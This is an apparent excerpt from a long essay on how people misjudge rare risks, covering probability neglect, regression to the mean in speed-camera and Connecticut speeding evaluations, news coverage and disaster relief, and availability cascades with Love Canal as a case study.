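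The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001). *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* asked people to imagine an experiment with some risk of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answer was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Other people were asked about a $20 penalty instead, and their median answers were $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance.

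Zeckhauser and Sunstein also report that people would pay a median of $19.86 to avoid a shock that was certain. The median therefore rose by $3 between a 1% and a 99% chance, and by almost $10 from 99% to 100%. If people had paid in proportion to the risk, they would have paid about 20 cents to avoid a 1% chance. They seem to have taken probability into account mainly by distinguishing a shock that would happen from one that might.

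### Arsenic in the water

Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked Harvard law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either one in 100,000 or one in 1,000,000. These risks were close to the figures the Environmental Protection Agency was using to regulate arsenic in drinking water. They described the cancer to some students as gruesome and intensely painful.

| Risk eliminated | Plain description: mean (median), group size | Emotional description: mean (median), group size |
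|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241.25 ($100), 20 students | $250.00 ($100), 13 students |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59.21 ($25), 19 students | $211.67 ($200), 15 students |

With the plain description, a tenfold risk brought an average payment about four times as high, which is close to what the 1992 formula would suggest. With the emotional one, the average rose by only 18% and the median fell by half. (A sentence in the draft attaches the statistically significant difference to the emotional description, but the table fits only the plain one.)

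With 13 to 20 people per group, a study can detect a difference as large as the one between $59 and $241, but it is much harder to show that there is no difference. In the group of 13, one student switching from $100 to $800 would have raised the average by $54. Zeckhauser and Sunstein do not report how widely the answers varied. If the standard deviation was around $250, the margin of error on the difference between the two emotional groups would be nearly $200 either way. Students who heard the gruesome description might then have been willing to pay no more to avoid a risk ten times as large, or they might have been willing to pay twice as much.

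Another problem is that the answer sheet may have produced some of the apparent neglect. Students ticked one of seven amounts, the highest of which was "$800 or more". Someone who would pay $25 to remove the smaller risk could give a nearly proportional answer for the larger one by ticking $200 or $400, but someone who would pay $200 could not give the proportional answer of $2,000. The gruesome description raised payments for the smaller risk, which left less room for them to rise for the larger one.

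Sunstein had already run the study on 83 law students at the University of Chicago, with weaker results. When the risk was ten times higher, the average payment rose from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the emotional one. The proportional increase was smaller with the emotional description, as he expected, but the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

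Both studies clearly show that payments rise much less than risk does. It is less certain whether emotion makes this worse.

If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the illustrative figure used for Florida's sharks, the typical Harvard student offered the right amount to remove the larger cancer risk but too much to remove the smaller one. At that value, removing a one-in-100,000 risk of fatal cancer is worth $100, which was the median answer with either description. Removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth $10, but the median answers were $25 and $200, depending on the description. If the public behaves the same way, it will overreact most to the least likely dangers.

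### Shocks, radon and nuclear waste

In a later class, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked the same students how much they would have to receive to accept either a certain electric shock or a 1% chance of one. To encourage honest answers, they arranged to carry out the deal with anyone whose price was below their offer. For a shock that day, the median price was $50 both for a certain shock (12 students) and for a 1% chance (23 students). For a shock a year later, the medians were $100 for a certain shock (14 students) and $50 for a 1% chance (21 students). A few very high answers raised the averages to $1,283 and $661 for a shock that day, and to $1,966 and $824 for one in a year. None of the differences came close to statistical significance.

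The study did not include an unemotional loss for comparison, so it cannot show that fear was the cause. The students may have just named a price for taking part in something unpleasant. Zeckhauser and Sunstein had also expected a year of waiting to increase the anxiety, the price and the neglect of probability, but they found no sign of this.

Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to two sources of radiation: nuclear waste, which a company or government creates and other people have to live near, and radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements and makes nobody angry. Sunstein reports that people reacted equally strongly to nuclear waste whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in a million, while the size of the risk did affect their reactions to radon. At equal risk, people felt much more threatened by the waste and were more willing to act against it. Outrage had about as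 large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk, partly because people responded so little to differences in risk.

Some scholars argue that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" and reasonably care about more than the number of deaths, including whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fairly shared. Sunstein accepts that there is some truth in this, but doubts that it explains most disagreements with experts. Such concerns can explain why people fear nuclear waste more than equally dangerous radon. It is harder to see why they would lead people to ignore a tenfold difference in the danger from the waste, unless people object to the imposition itself. Zeckhauser and Sunstein allow for that possibility, since people might want compensation for their outrage that hardly depends on the probability of harm.

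### How well probability neglect holds up

Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred cash to an exciting prize when either was certain, but preferred the exciting prize when the chance of winning was small. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, could not reproduce this finding. FORRT's register of replication attempts lists a tiny effect in the opposite direction in its entry for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Hoping for a prize differs from fearing a shock, so this does not refute the $7 and $10 results for shocks. But both findings are supposed to follow from the same theory, so the failure of one makes the theory harder to rely on.

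Emotion may even sharpen attention to probability in some settings. *Information Use Differences in Hot and Cold Risk Processing* describes a card game in which players focused more on the probability of a loss in an emotionally charged version than in a calmer one. One suggested reason is that the odds changed over a series of bets, which drew players' attention to them, whereas people are less sensitive to probability in a single choice. A frightened citizen deciding whether to support a new law is closer to making a single choice.

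Probability appears to affect people's feelings less than their decisions. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited through a countdown to a possible shock. Their bodies responded to how strong the shock would be, but not to how likely it was. In another study, people took account of the probabilities when pricing risky investments, but the worry they reported hardly varied with those probabilities. Public fear alone therefore doesn't reliably show that people will accept any cost to reduce the danger.

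Most of these studies also asked about hypothetical payments, and usually showed each person only one risk. Few people can judge how large a risk of one in 100,000 is without a comparison. Showing them several risks together helps only somewhat. In one survey that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by four in 100,000, although a proportional payment would be three times as much. Comparisons with familiar dangers help more, especially when they come from a source that people trust.

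### Rare events learned from experience

Participants in all of the experiments on stated odds were told that the rare event existed. Hertwig and colleagues tested what happens when people have to find out for themselves. They gave six choices between gambles to 100 students in Israel. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which produced a random outcome from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money. Four of the six choices show the pattern (each point was worth two cents).

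| Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took it after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

The problem in the last row most resembles a disaster. Most of the students who read about the one-in-ten chance of a large loss paid to avoid it, while most of those who learned about it from experience accepted it. In all six problems, the two groups' choices differed in the direction we would expect if people who learn from experience give the rare event too little weight. Five of the differences were statistically significant.

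Hertwig and colleagues found two causes. The first was that people stopped looking early, after a median of 15 presses across the two buttons. In a short series, a rare event usually turns up less often than its true probability implies, as it did for 78% of the students. All 12 students who had seen fewer large losses than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen at least as many as expected.

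The other cause was that students gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen most recently. Outcomes from the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of the final choices, while those from the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes, so it tended to get too little weight.

If a disaster strikes a country once a century on average, about three in five people will live through 50 years without seeing one. Judging by experience alone, they will think it almost never happens. Most of the others will have seen exactly one and will think it happens every 50 years. Personal experience therefore gives almost everyone the wrong frequency, and more people underestimate the risk than overestimate it.

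Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection by Craig Fox and Liat Hadar, who suggested that the gap comes from sampling error. On that view, the students weighed what they had seen sensibly but had not seen enough. The dispute hardly affects predictions of what the public will do before a disaster, since people who have never experienced the danger will neglect it either way. It matters more for the remedy, because a longer record should correct the neglect if a short one is the only cause, but showing people the history of floods or pandemics will not be enough if they also discount rare events they have seen.

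Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination as an example. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain combined vaccine. The family doctor knows the figure too, but has vaccinated hundreds of children and never seen it happen. The parent is likely to give the risk of a seizure too much weight, and the doctor too little.

Hertwig and colleagues cite research in which doctors properly used base rates they had learned from their own patients, but not base rates given to them as numbers. Experience may therefore protect people against the mistake made about Jack and Dick, provided the event is common enough for them to have encountered it repeatedly.

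### Weak evidence and strong evidence

People may also overreact to news because they misjudge how much it reveals. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this on 500 people using decks of cards. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the chance that the deck was green. If 55% of the green deck and 45% of the purple deck are diamonds, seeing a diamond means there is a 55% chance that the deck is green.

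Augenblick and colleagues tested how people respond to 16 strengths of evidence, some of them close to worthless. People treated the weakest evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was. They overreacted when the correct probability was below about 64% and underreacted when it was above that. Earlier experiments had usually found that people respond too little, but they had nearly always used stronger evidence.

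Their explanation is that people are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is, so they guess a strength nearer the middle. On average, people behaved as if the strength were 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the true strength (the natural logarithm of how many times more likely one deck is to produce the card than the other). By that formula, a card that should raise someone's estimate from 50% to 55% raises it to about 56.5%, while a card that should raise it to 90% raises it to only about 83%.

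The pattern also appears where people have money at stake. Augenblick and colleagues used the principle that beliefs should, on average, move only as much as uncertainty falls. They measured movement by adding up the squares of each change in probability, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*). Someone who goes straight from 50% to certainty moves by 0.25, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.25. If she first swings to 80% and back, she moves by 0.43 for the same fall in uncertainty. This can happen to someone who updates correctly, but on average her movement will equal the fall in her uncertainty. In more than 20,000 sporting events on a betting exchange, and in 5,500 days of trading in options on American shares, beliefs moved too much when the result was still far off and a day's news revealed little. They tended to move too little near the end, when news revealed more.

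People may overreact to rare events that provide weak evidence and underreact to those that provide strong evidence. One more mass shooting is weak evidence about who commits them, so we should expect people to make too much of it. Learning that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would be much stronger evidence that leaks are common. With Alexander's figures, the card formula implies that people would raise their probability that leaks are common to about 73%, slightly below the correct 76%. An accident that shows the official safety figures to be badly wrong is stronger evidence still, so people may learn too little from it.

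Augenblick and colleagues confirmed another old finding, that people respond too little to the number of pieces of evidence. Seeing three cards changed participants' beliefs less than it should have. This matters when people weigh one vivid event against a long record, because the record is persuasive only through the number of its entries. The experiment also shows that people can overreact to weak evidence without fear. But the cards, unlike a real attack, involved no victims or press coverage, and the participants knew exactly what was in each deck. It is unknown how much of the response to a real attack comes from this overreaction to weak evidence.

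### Before the event and after it

Neglect before an event is easier to explain than overreaction after it. Nobody has yet drawn attention to the danger, so most people rely on their own experience, which includes no examples of it. If they think about how likely it is at all, nothing comes to mind.

People may ignore a small risk even when they know the figure. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after being told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip. That is understandable for one trip, but over 40,000 trips the risk adds up to about a one-in-100 chance of death. Small risks also add up across people. One person can sensibly ignore a one-in-500,000 risk of death, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will die.

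When experimenters offer insurance against unlikely losses, people treat risks below some level as zero and pay little or nothing, but they pay far more than the expected loss for risks above that level. Another study that Sunstein cites found that people would pay about the same average premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. People seem to classify risks as "safe" or "unsafe" and largely ignore differences within each category.

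The habit of treating dangers as either negligible or serious explains both neglect and overreaction. After a disaster, people start to take seriously a danger they had dismissed, and the response can go from nothing to a great deal although the probability has hardly changed. Availability is the most likely trigger, since the event gives people an example they lacked. Probability neglect would then explain why official reassurance often fails. In 1989, when a campaign linked Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, to cancer in children, the government's statements that the risk was low did little to reduce the demand for action. But people who distrust the government would react the same way, so the case does not show that the public was ignoring the odds.

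Prospect theory probably explains less of the reaction in the first days after an event, because few people have been given any odds to overweight. It becomes more relevant when people debate remedies, because it predicts that they will pay extra for a measure that promises to remove a risk completely. Base-rate neglect explains why the public becomes suspicious of people and objects that resemble the last attacker or bomb.

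Experience can reduce the fear of a rare loss. In later experiments, people read the odds and then chose repeatedly, seeing the result each time. At first, they preferred a certain loss of 1 to a one-in-20 chance of losing 20. After fewer than five rounds, they began to prefer the gamble because it had usually led to no loss.

Something similar may be true of frequent flyers. Sunstein cites Matthew Harrington's finding that they were willing to give up less money and waiting time than other travellers to reduce the small risk of an air disaster. Sunstein's explanation is that frequent flyers notice the burden of the precautions because they queue every week. Hertwig's experiments suggest another explanation, which is that they have taken hundreds of flights and landed safely every time.

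## Regression to the mean and the credit given to new measures

Experience can also mislead people about whether a new measure worked. Governments usually act after an unusually bad year, and a better year usually follows, whatever they do. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low value to be followed by one nearer the average. People tend to credit the new measure for the improvement.

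### A thousand identical roads

Chance alone can produce this effect. Suppose a county has 1,000 equally dangerous stretches of road, each averaging two crashes a year, and that crashes happen independently, so the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution. In any year, about 53 of the sites will have five or more crashes. Those sites will average 5.4 crashes each, or about 286 in total.

The county puts a speed camera at each of them, and the cameras have no effect. The next year, the 53 sites average two crashes each, like everywhere else, and their total drops to about 106. The county can truthfully announce that crashes fell by 63% where it installed cameras. But about 50 of the other sites have a bad year that same year, and the county as a whole has about 2,000 crashes in both years.

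Real roads differ in how dangerous they are, so a site with a bad record is usually somewhat dangerous as well as unlucky. Only the bad luck disappears the next year. *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards* (Maher, 2015) compares this to golf. The ten leaders after two rounds of the Open are very good golfers who have also been lucky, and they typically take about four more strokes per round in the last two.

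### The Connecticut crackdown

In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days, and for longer if they did it again. He appointed the local judges, and threatened not to reappoint lenient ones. In the first half of 1956, the state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding, up from 231 a year earlier. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff claimed to have saved 40 lives.

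Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, considered six other explanations for a fall like this. Something else might have happened in 1956, such as unusually dry weather. Roads and medical care might have been improving anyway. Publicity about the 1955 death toll might have made drivers more careful, or officials might have changed how they counted deaths. The toll might vary a lot from year to year. And if the high toll of 1955 caused the crackdown, regression alone would tend to make the 1956 toll lower.

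They found no outside event likely to explain the fall and no change in the records, but the last two explanations were harder to dismiss. Between 1951 and 1959, several other yearly changes were as large as the fall in 1956, and the rise in 1955 was more than twice as large. If the danger was the same in both years and each death was independent, chance would produce a difference of 40 or more deaths about one time in ten. A fall that large would be more likely after a year chosen because its death toll was high.

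The timing also suggests regression to the mean. By the start of September 1956, 194 people had died, compared with 195 by the same point in 1955. So 39 of the 40 lives Ribicoff counted as saved came from the last four months of the year, when 90 people died, compared with 129 in the same months of 1955. Deaths had averaged about 24 a month in the first eight months of 1955 and 32 a month in the last four, so most of the apparent success came from comparing 1956 with the exceptionally bad months just before the crackdown.

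Campbell and Ross then compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Deaths per head fell in all five states in 1956, and they fell more in Rhode Island than in Connecticut. But over the next three years Connecticut's rate kept falling while Rhode Island's rose, and the gap between Connecticut and the other four states combined widened steadily. Regression can explain a fall from a peak but does not plausibly explain that widening gap. In the most powerful statistical test Campbell and Ross cite, a result as strong as Connecticut's would occur by chance between 5% and 7% of the time.

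They concluded that there was no unequivocal proof that the crackdown saved lives. That seems right, though the later years make it reasonably likely that it saved some. The comparison may understate the effect if Connecticut's crackdown also slowed drivers in neighbouring states. But 40 lives is not a good estimate of the benefit, and the policy also had drawbacks. Many people relied on their cars to get to work, and some kept driving with a suspended licence.

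### What speed cameras achieved

British speed cameras raise the same problem, because official guidelines require authorities to put them where there have been many accidents. In June 2004, a minister told Parliament that cameras had cut deaths and serious injuries at their sites by 40% (Hansard, 2004). The evaluation behind that figure allowed for national trends but not for regression to the mean.

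Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, separated the causes of the fall at 62 fixed cameras on 30 mph roads. They compared the three years before each camera was installed with up to three years after, within 500 metres of the camera.

| Source of the change | All injury accidents | Fatal and serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | −5% | −18% |
| National trend | +4% | −5% |
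| Drivers choosing other roads | −5% | −5% |
| Slower or more careful driving | −19% | −6% |
| **Total change observed** | **−26%** | **−34%** |

(The first column does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Regression to the mean accounted for more than half of the fall in fatal and serious accidents. The cameras cut these accidents by an estimated 11%, but the margin of error ran from a 26% fall to a 9% rise, and there were too few serious accidents to tell whether the cameras had prevented any. The evidence was much stronger for injury accidents as a whole, which the cameras cut by about 25%, although some of those accidents may have moved to other roads along with the traffic.

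### How to estimate the luck

Mountain and colleagues measured regression with a method called empirical Bayes. They first predicted how many accidents each site should have had, using its traffic, length and junctions and the record of similar roads. They then took a weighted average of that prediction and the number that actually happened:

expected accidents = α × predicted + (1 − α) × observed, where α = 1 / (1 + predicted / K).

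*K* describes how much similar roads differ from one another. The more they differ, the smaller *K* is, and the more weight the site's own record should get. For all injury accidents on a typical road in the study, *K* was 1.9.

Suppose the model predicts six accidents in three years, but a site has 12. The prediction gets a weight of 24% and the observed count gets the other 76%, so the best estimate of the site's usual number is 10.6. If there are eight accidents in the three years after the camera goes up, the number has fallen 33% from the observed 12, but only 24% from the estimated 10.6. The last step is to adjust for the national trend.

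This is the same gamma rule that forecasters use for rare events, with a prior equivalent to 1.9 accidents. It also explains why regression was so much larger for serious accidents, since more of a peak is likely to be luck when counts are small. If the model predicts one serious accident and a site has three, the same *K* gives an estimate of 1.7, so we should expect a fall of 44% even without a camera.

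The estimate depends on which roads count as similar. In *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, a review for a motoring charity, Allsop (2010) thought Mountain and colleagues had probably compared the camera sites with roads that were too safe. Police and engineers picked camera sites partly because speeding had caused crashes there, so the sites may have been more dangerous than their traffic and junctions suggested. If so, the method would count some of that extra danger as bad luck and underestimate the cameras' effect.

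*The national safety camera programme*, the official four-year evaluation by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, included an empirical Bayes analysis of 216 urban sites. The analysis reduced the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions from 52% to 18% at sites with mobile cameras, and from 39% to 24% at sites with fixed cameras. These sites were not typical of the whole programme, so the size of the correction elsewhere is uncertain.

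### Longer baselines and comparison groups

A simpler remedy is to leave the bad years that led to the decision out of the baseline. Transport Scotland says the ideal baseline is three years between the decision to install a camera and its installation, but such a gap is rare. Researchers can use earlier years instead. Allsop obtained figures from several local partnerships for the three years before the usual baseline. Their camera sites had 757 serious collisions or casualties in those earlier years. Had they followed the national trend, the count would have fallen to about 681 in the baseline years, but it rose to 910. If the sites would otherwise have followed that trend, about a quarter of the baseline count was a temporary peak.

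A later RAC Foundation analysis by Allsop left out the three years before installation, according to the statistics website Understanding Uncertainty. Road Safety GB's *Deaths and serious injuries down a quarter near speed cameras* (2013) reports that the analysis covered 551 fixed cameras and found that fatal and serious collisions fell by 27% and all injury collisions by 15%. Maher got similar results from the same areas. But when he studied London's cameras, he had to go back five years to avoid the peak, and then found no significant effect. The weakness of this method is that researchers seldom know exactly which years officials relied on when choosing a site.

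Comparison sites correct for regression to the mean only if their recent records were equally bad. In 2014, Transport for London announced that deaths and serious injuries had fallen by 58% at its camera sites, but Maher points out that they had fallen by the same percentage across London. Comparing camera sites with the whole city removes the general trend, but not regression, because most of the city's roads were not at a peak. A study that Allsop describes matched 77 London camera sites to others with similar collision histories and traffic, and attributed a 21% reduction in fatal and serious collisions to the cameras.

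Another solution is to count accidents across a whole area, where sites that just had a bad year should balance sites that just had a good one. An early trial in West London did this, using the rest of London for comparison. Allsop estimates that speed cameras prevented about 115 fatal or serious collisions there over three years, after subtracting extra collisions on nearby roads and the effect of red-light cameras.

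A comparison is more convincing when the change happens on a known date and researchers have data for many months before and after it. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, give the example of new driving laws in San Diego and Arizona in 1982. Deaths fell in both places, but there was no similar drop at either time in El Paso, which had not changed its laws.

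These methods do not all produce the same estimate. *Quantifying the causal effect of speed cameras on road traffic accidents* (2017) compared sites with and without cameras and found an average reduction of up to 30%. Statisticians at Newcastle University give a wider range in the York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025). Casualties at mobile camera sites in the Northumbria police area fell by 32%, but only 7% was due to the cameras. In an early study of North Yorkshire, casualties fell by 28%, of which 20% was due to the cameras.

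Their latest analysis covers 49 sites in York and North Yorkshire, where casualties fell from 339 in the five years before the cameras to 209 in the five years after. They attribute about 120 of the 130 fewer casualties to the cameras, a reduction of around 36%. This may be too generous, because they estimated each site's trend from earlier years and did not compare the later period with roads without cameras. At any site where the later period included 2020, the camera's estimated effect would therefore include the effect of lighter traffic during the pandemic. Together, the studies make it likely that cameras reduce accidents, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

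### When quiet years are almost no evidence

Researchers can correct for regression at speed cameras because there are hundreds of sites and thousands of accidents. A country that suffers one catastrophe has much less data. Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens once a century on average, and after one the government adopts a measure that either halves the risk or does nothing. The chance of ten years without another disaster is about 95% if the measure works and 90% if it does not. After those ten years, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only about 51% confident that the measure works. She would need about 220 years without a disaster to reach 75%.

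The absence of an equally deadly attack in the United States since September 2001 is therefore weak evidence that the security measures adopted afterward worked, and it doesn't show that they were unnecessary. The case for these measures has to rest on other evidence, such as whether they stop test attacks or make specific plots harder to carry out.

### Keeping what fails and dropping what works

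Overlooking regression is easy to confuse with base-rate neglect because both come from ignoring the long-run average. Base-rate neglect is a mistake about the case at hand, while overlooking regression is a mistake about what will happen next. A councillor neglects the base rate if he decides that a road with five crashes must be dangerous without asking how common dangerous roads are. He overlooks regression if he credits a new camera when the road has only two crashes the next year.

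In the imaginary county, that second mistake would keep a useless policy in place indefinitely. If the council put cameras at each year's worst sites, it would have about 420 cameras after ten years. Each new batch would seem to have cut crashes at its sites by 63%, but the county would still have 2,000 crashes a year. Anyone who proposed removing the cameras would have to argue against ten years of apparent success.

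The opposite mistake is to abandon a useful measure because the danger seems to have passed. If a camera cuts a site's average from four crashes a year to two, the site will have no crashes in about one year in seven. A council short of money may then conclude that the site no longer needs a camera, although its average would go back to four without one. When British camera budgets were under threat in 2010, Allsop estimated that shutting down every camera could lead to about 800 more deaths and serious injuries a year.

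Chance can also make a useful measure look harmful. In 2004, some newspapers singled out the "worst" speed cameras, where serious accidents had increased after installation. Mountain and colleagues explain that this can happen simply because a site happened to have unusually few accidents in the years before it got a camera.

Repealing a safety measure can do serious harm. Researchers attributed about 12,500 deaths in the United States between 1995 and 2005 to letting states set their own speed limits, according to *Speed kills* in Maclean's. But those deaths don't show that Congress repealed the national limit because it thought the danger had passed. The limit was introduced during the 1970s oil crisis to save fuel, so many people had other reasons to want it repealed.

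### Where a return to the average is not safe to expect

The long-run average may be changing. Campbell and Ross note that in a series of yearly figures, regression is towards the trend line, which may be rising. Suppose that 100 of the county's 1,000 roads have become twice as dangerous and now average four crashes a year. About 84 roads will have five or more crashes in a year, and 37 of them will be among those that got worse. The next year, these 84 roads will average 2.9 crashes, down from 5.7 the year before. This large fall is still due to luck, but nearly half of the 84 roads have a real problem that the council should fix.

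Events that provoke others, such as attacks that inspire copycats, also delay the return to the average. A measure adopted right after the first attack may seem to fail while the copycat attacks continue and then seem to work when they become less frequent, even if it has no effect.

Some kinds of disaster have no stable average to return to. If events ten times as large are less than ten times as rare, the largest ones contribute so much to the total that the average keeps rising as the record gets longer. Clauset and Woodard's estimate suggests terrorist attacks do not fit this pattern, but one enormous attack can still greatly change the average death toll. The attack after a record-breaking one will almost certainly be smaller, but the average of past attacks may be a poor guide to how bad a future one could be.

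## How news coverage and public pressure amplify a rare event

Most people know about rare events only from what they remember of the news. News organisations choose stories partly because the events are unusual, so readers who judge how common a harm is by how often it is reported will misjudge it.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared how many Americans died from each of 15 causes in 2023 with how much the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News wrote about each cause that year. These causes accounted for 76% of American deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from the 15 causes but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, and its share of the New York Times coverage was over 18,000 times its share of the deaths. Despite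 the three outlets' different politics, their coverage differed much less from one outlet to another than it did from the death statistics.

The most extreme ratio is partly a product of the method. Acisu (2025) explains in a methodological note, also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, that the count included articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts but only American deaths. There were many such articles because Hamas attacked Israel that October. The search terms for homicide included "assault" and "shooting", so that category partly measures general crime reporting. But a check on more than 200 American outlets gave similar results, and neither problem explains why heart disease gets so little attention.

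It is less clear how much this affects what people believe. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33% of people who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. But people who already worry about crime, or live where there is more of it, may follow crime news more often. Better evidence comes from Gallup, which has asked Americans 27 times since 1993 whether crime had risen in the past year. Most said yes in 23 of those surveys, even though crime fell a great deal over that period.

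### Competing news and disaster relief

Serious disasters attract both news coverage and aid, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that coverage affects policy. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, addressed this problem by looking at what else was in the news at the time. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The American government's disaster office sent relief to 19% of them, and the main television networks covered about 10%.

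Their first measure of competing news was whether a disaster coincided with the Olympics. The second, which they called news pressure, was the average number of minutes the evening news gave to its top three items over the 40 days after the disaster. Neither measure depends on how badly the victims need help. A disaster during the Olympics was about five percentage points less likely to appear on the news and six points less likely to receive relief.

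News pressure ranged from 4.4 to 14.2 minutes. Moving from the lowest value to the highest reduced the chance of relief by nearly eight percentage points, and a disaster at the highest value had to kill about six times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one at the lowest. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people to have the same chance as one at another time.

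News coverage has little effect on whether an enormous earthquake or a minor landslide gets relief, because the earthquake will get it anyway and the landslide is too small to get it even with coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points on average, but by about 70 points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. The second estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be as low as 20 points.

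Coverage itself likely influenced the decisions, although a big story may distract officials as well as journalists. The estimate was similar, though less precise, without the third of disasters that had the most competing news. The Olympics also compete for coverage, but they seldom keep diplomats busy.

The study measures whether the government sent any relief, not how much. For most of the period, an ambassador's declaration initially released at most $25,000. The study also shows neglect at least as clearly as overreaction. For the same chance of news coverage, a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcano, and a disaster in Africa 45 times as many as one in Europe.

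### How an availability cascade works

People learn about a danger from one another as well as from news coverage. In an availability cascade, repetition makes a belief seem more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, divide this process into an informational part and a reputational part.

The informational part can occur even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose a waste dump is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each resident has a private hint that is right two times out of three. The first two residents' hints point to danger, and both say so. The third resident's hint points to safety, but the two earlier hints outweigh it, so she should also say the dump is dangerous. Everyone after her is in the same position. A thousand people may end up agreeing because of two hints, and if the dump is safe, the chance that the first two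 hints are both wrong is one in nine.

Such a consensus should be easy to overturn, because one good soil test is better evidence than two hints. Reputational pressure helps explain why it can survive the test. People who doubt the danger keep quiet or pretend to agree, because they don't want their neighbours to think them stupid or callous. Others take the agreement as sincere and become more alarmed. As doubters fall silent, those who remain hear fewer people who share their view and may eventually stop doubting.

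Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start or steer a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They may be activists, companies, journalists or officials, and many sincerely believe what they say. Environmental groups publicise chemical spills, and businesses that want limits on damages publicise absurd jury awards. A campaign can succeed only if enough people are ready to believe it and have little information of their own.

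### Love Canal

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were later built.

The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and local newspapers began to report foul smells, black sludge and burned children. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. Early in 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding but said the levels were not threatening.

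That June, a resident named Lois Gibbs read about the canal in the Niagara Falls Gazette. She went door to door with a petition, became president of the homeowners' association and told residents to report every possible symptom to their doctors. The health department handed out blood test figures without explaining them, and the figures did not reassure residents.

In August, the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave. The other residents wanted to know why it was safe for them to stay. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move the 239 families nearest the canal, and President Carter declared a federal emergency.

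Scientists who re-examined the evidence soon began to say that officials had exaggerated the danger, but two alarming studies kept people afraid. One, presented to Congress in 1979, reported very high rates of miscarriage and other illness. The other reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and someone leaked it to the press before other scientists had reviewed it. Later reviewers rejected both. In May 1980, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. A panel appointed by Carey had endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but its conclusion made little difference.

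Congress passed the Superfund law that year to clean up abandoned waste sites, with $1.6 billion for the first five years. By 1994 it had provided $13.6 billion. The EPA had been working on such a law before Love Canal became famous, but Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to its passage.

They conclude that nobody has proved the canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. They cite state health studies that found no abnormal trends, and federal tests in 1982 that found the emergency zone as habitable as comparable areas. At one point they question whether there was any contamination, although they also report that tests had found carcinogens in the basements.

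The later evidence is less reassuring than their account. The 1982 verdict did not cover the houses right beside the canal, which the authorities demolished. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said in 1983 that the data could not show whether the surrounding area was safe or unsafe. State researchers followed former residents for decades and found overall death and cancer rates close to normal. But in 2011 they reported more premature births than expected among babies born there before the evacuation. A few hundred families are too few to rule out a moderate increase in a rare disease.

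The relocation and the Superfund law should also be judged separately. Moving the 700 families cost at least $3 million, and the federal government gave another $15 million to help with new homes. At the illustrative value of $10 million per death prevented, the relocation would have justified that cost by preventing about two deaths. It could have been a reasonable precaution while the evidence was unclear, even if most residents overestimated the danger.

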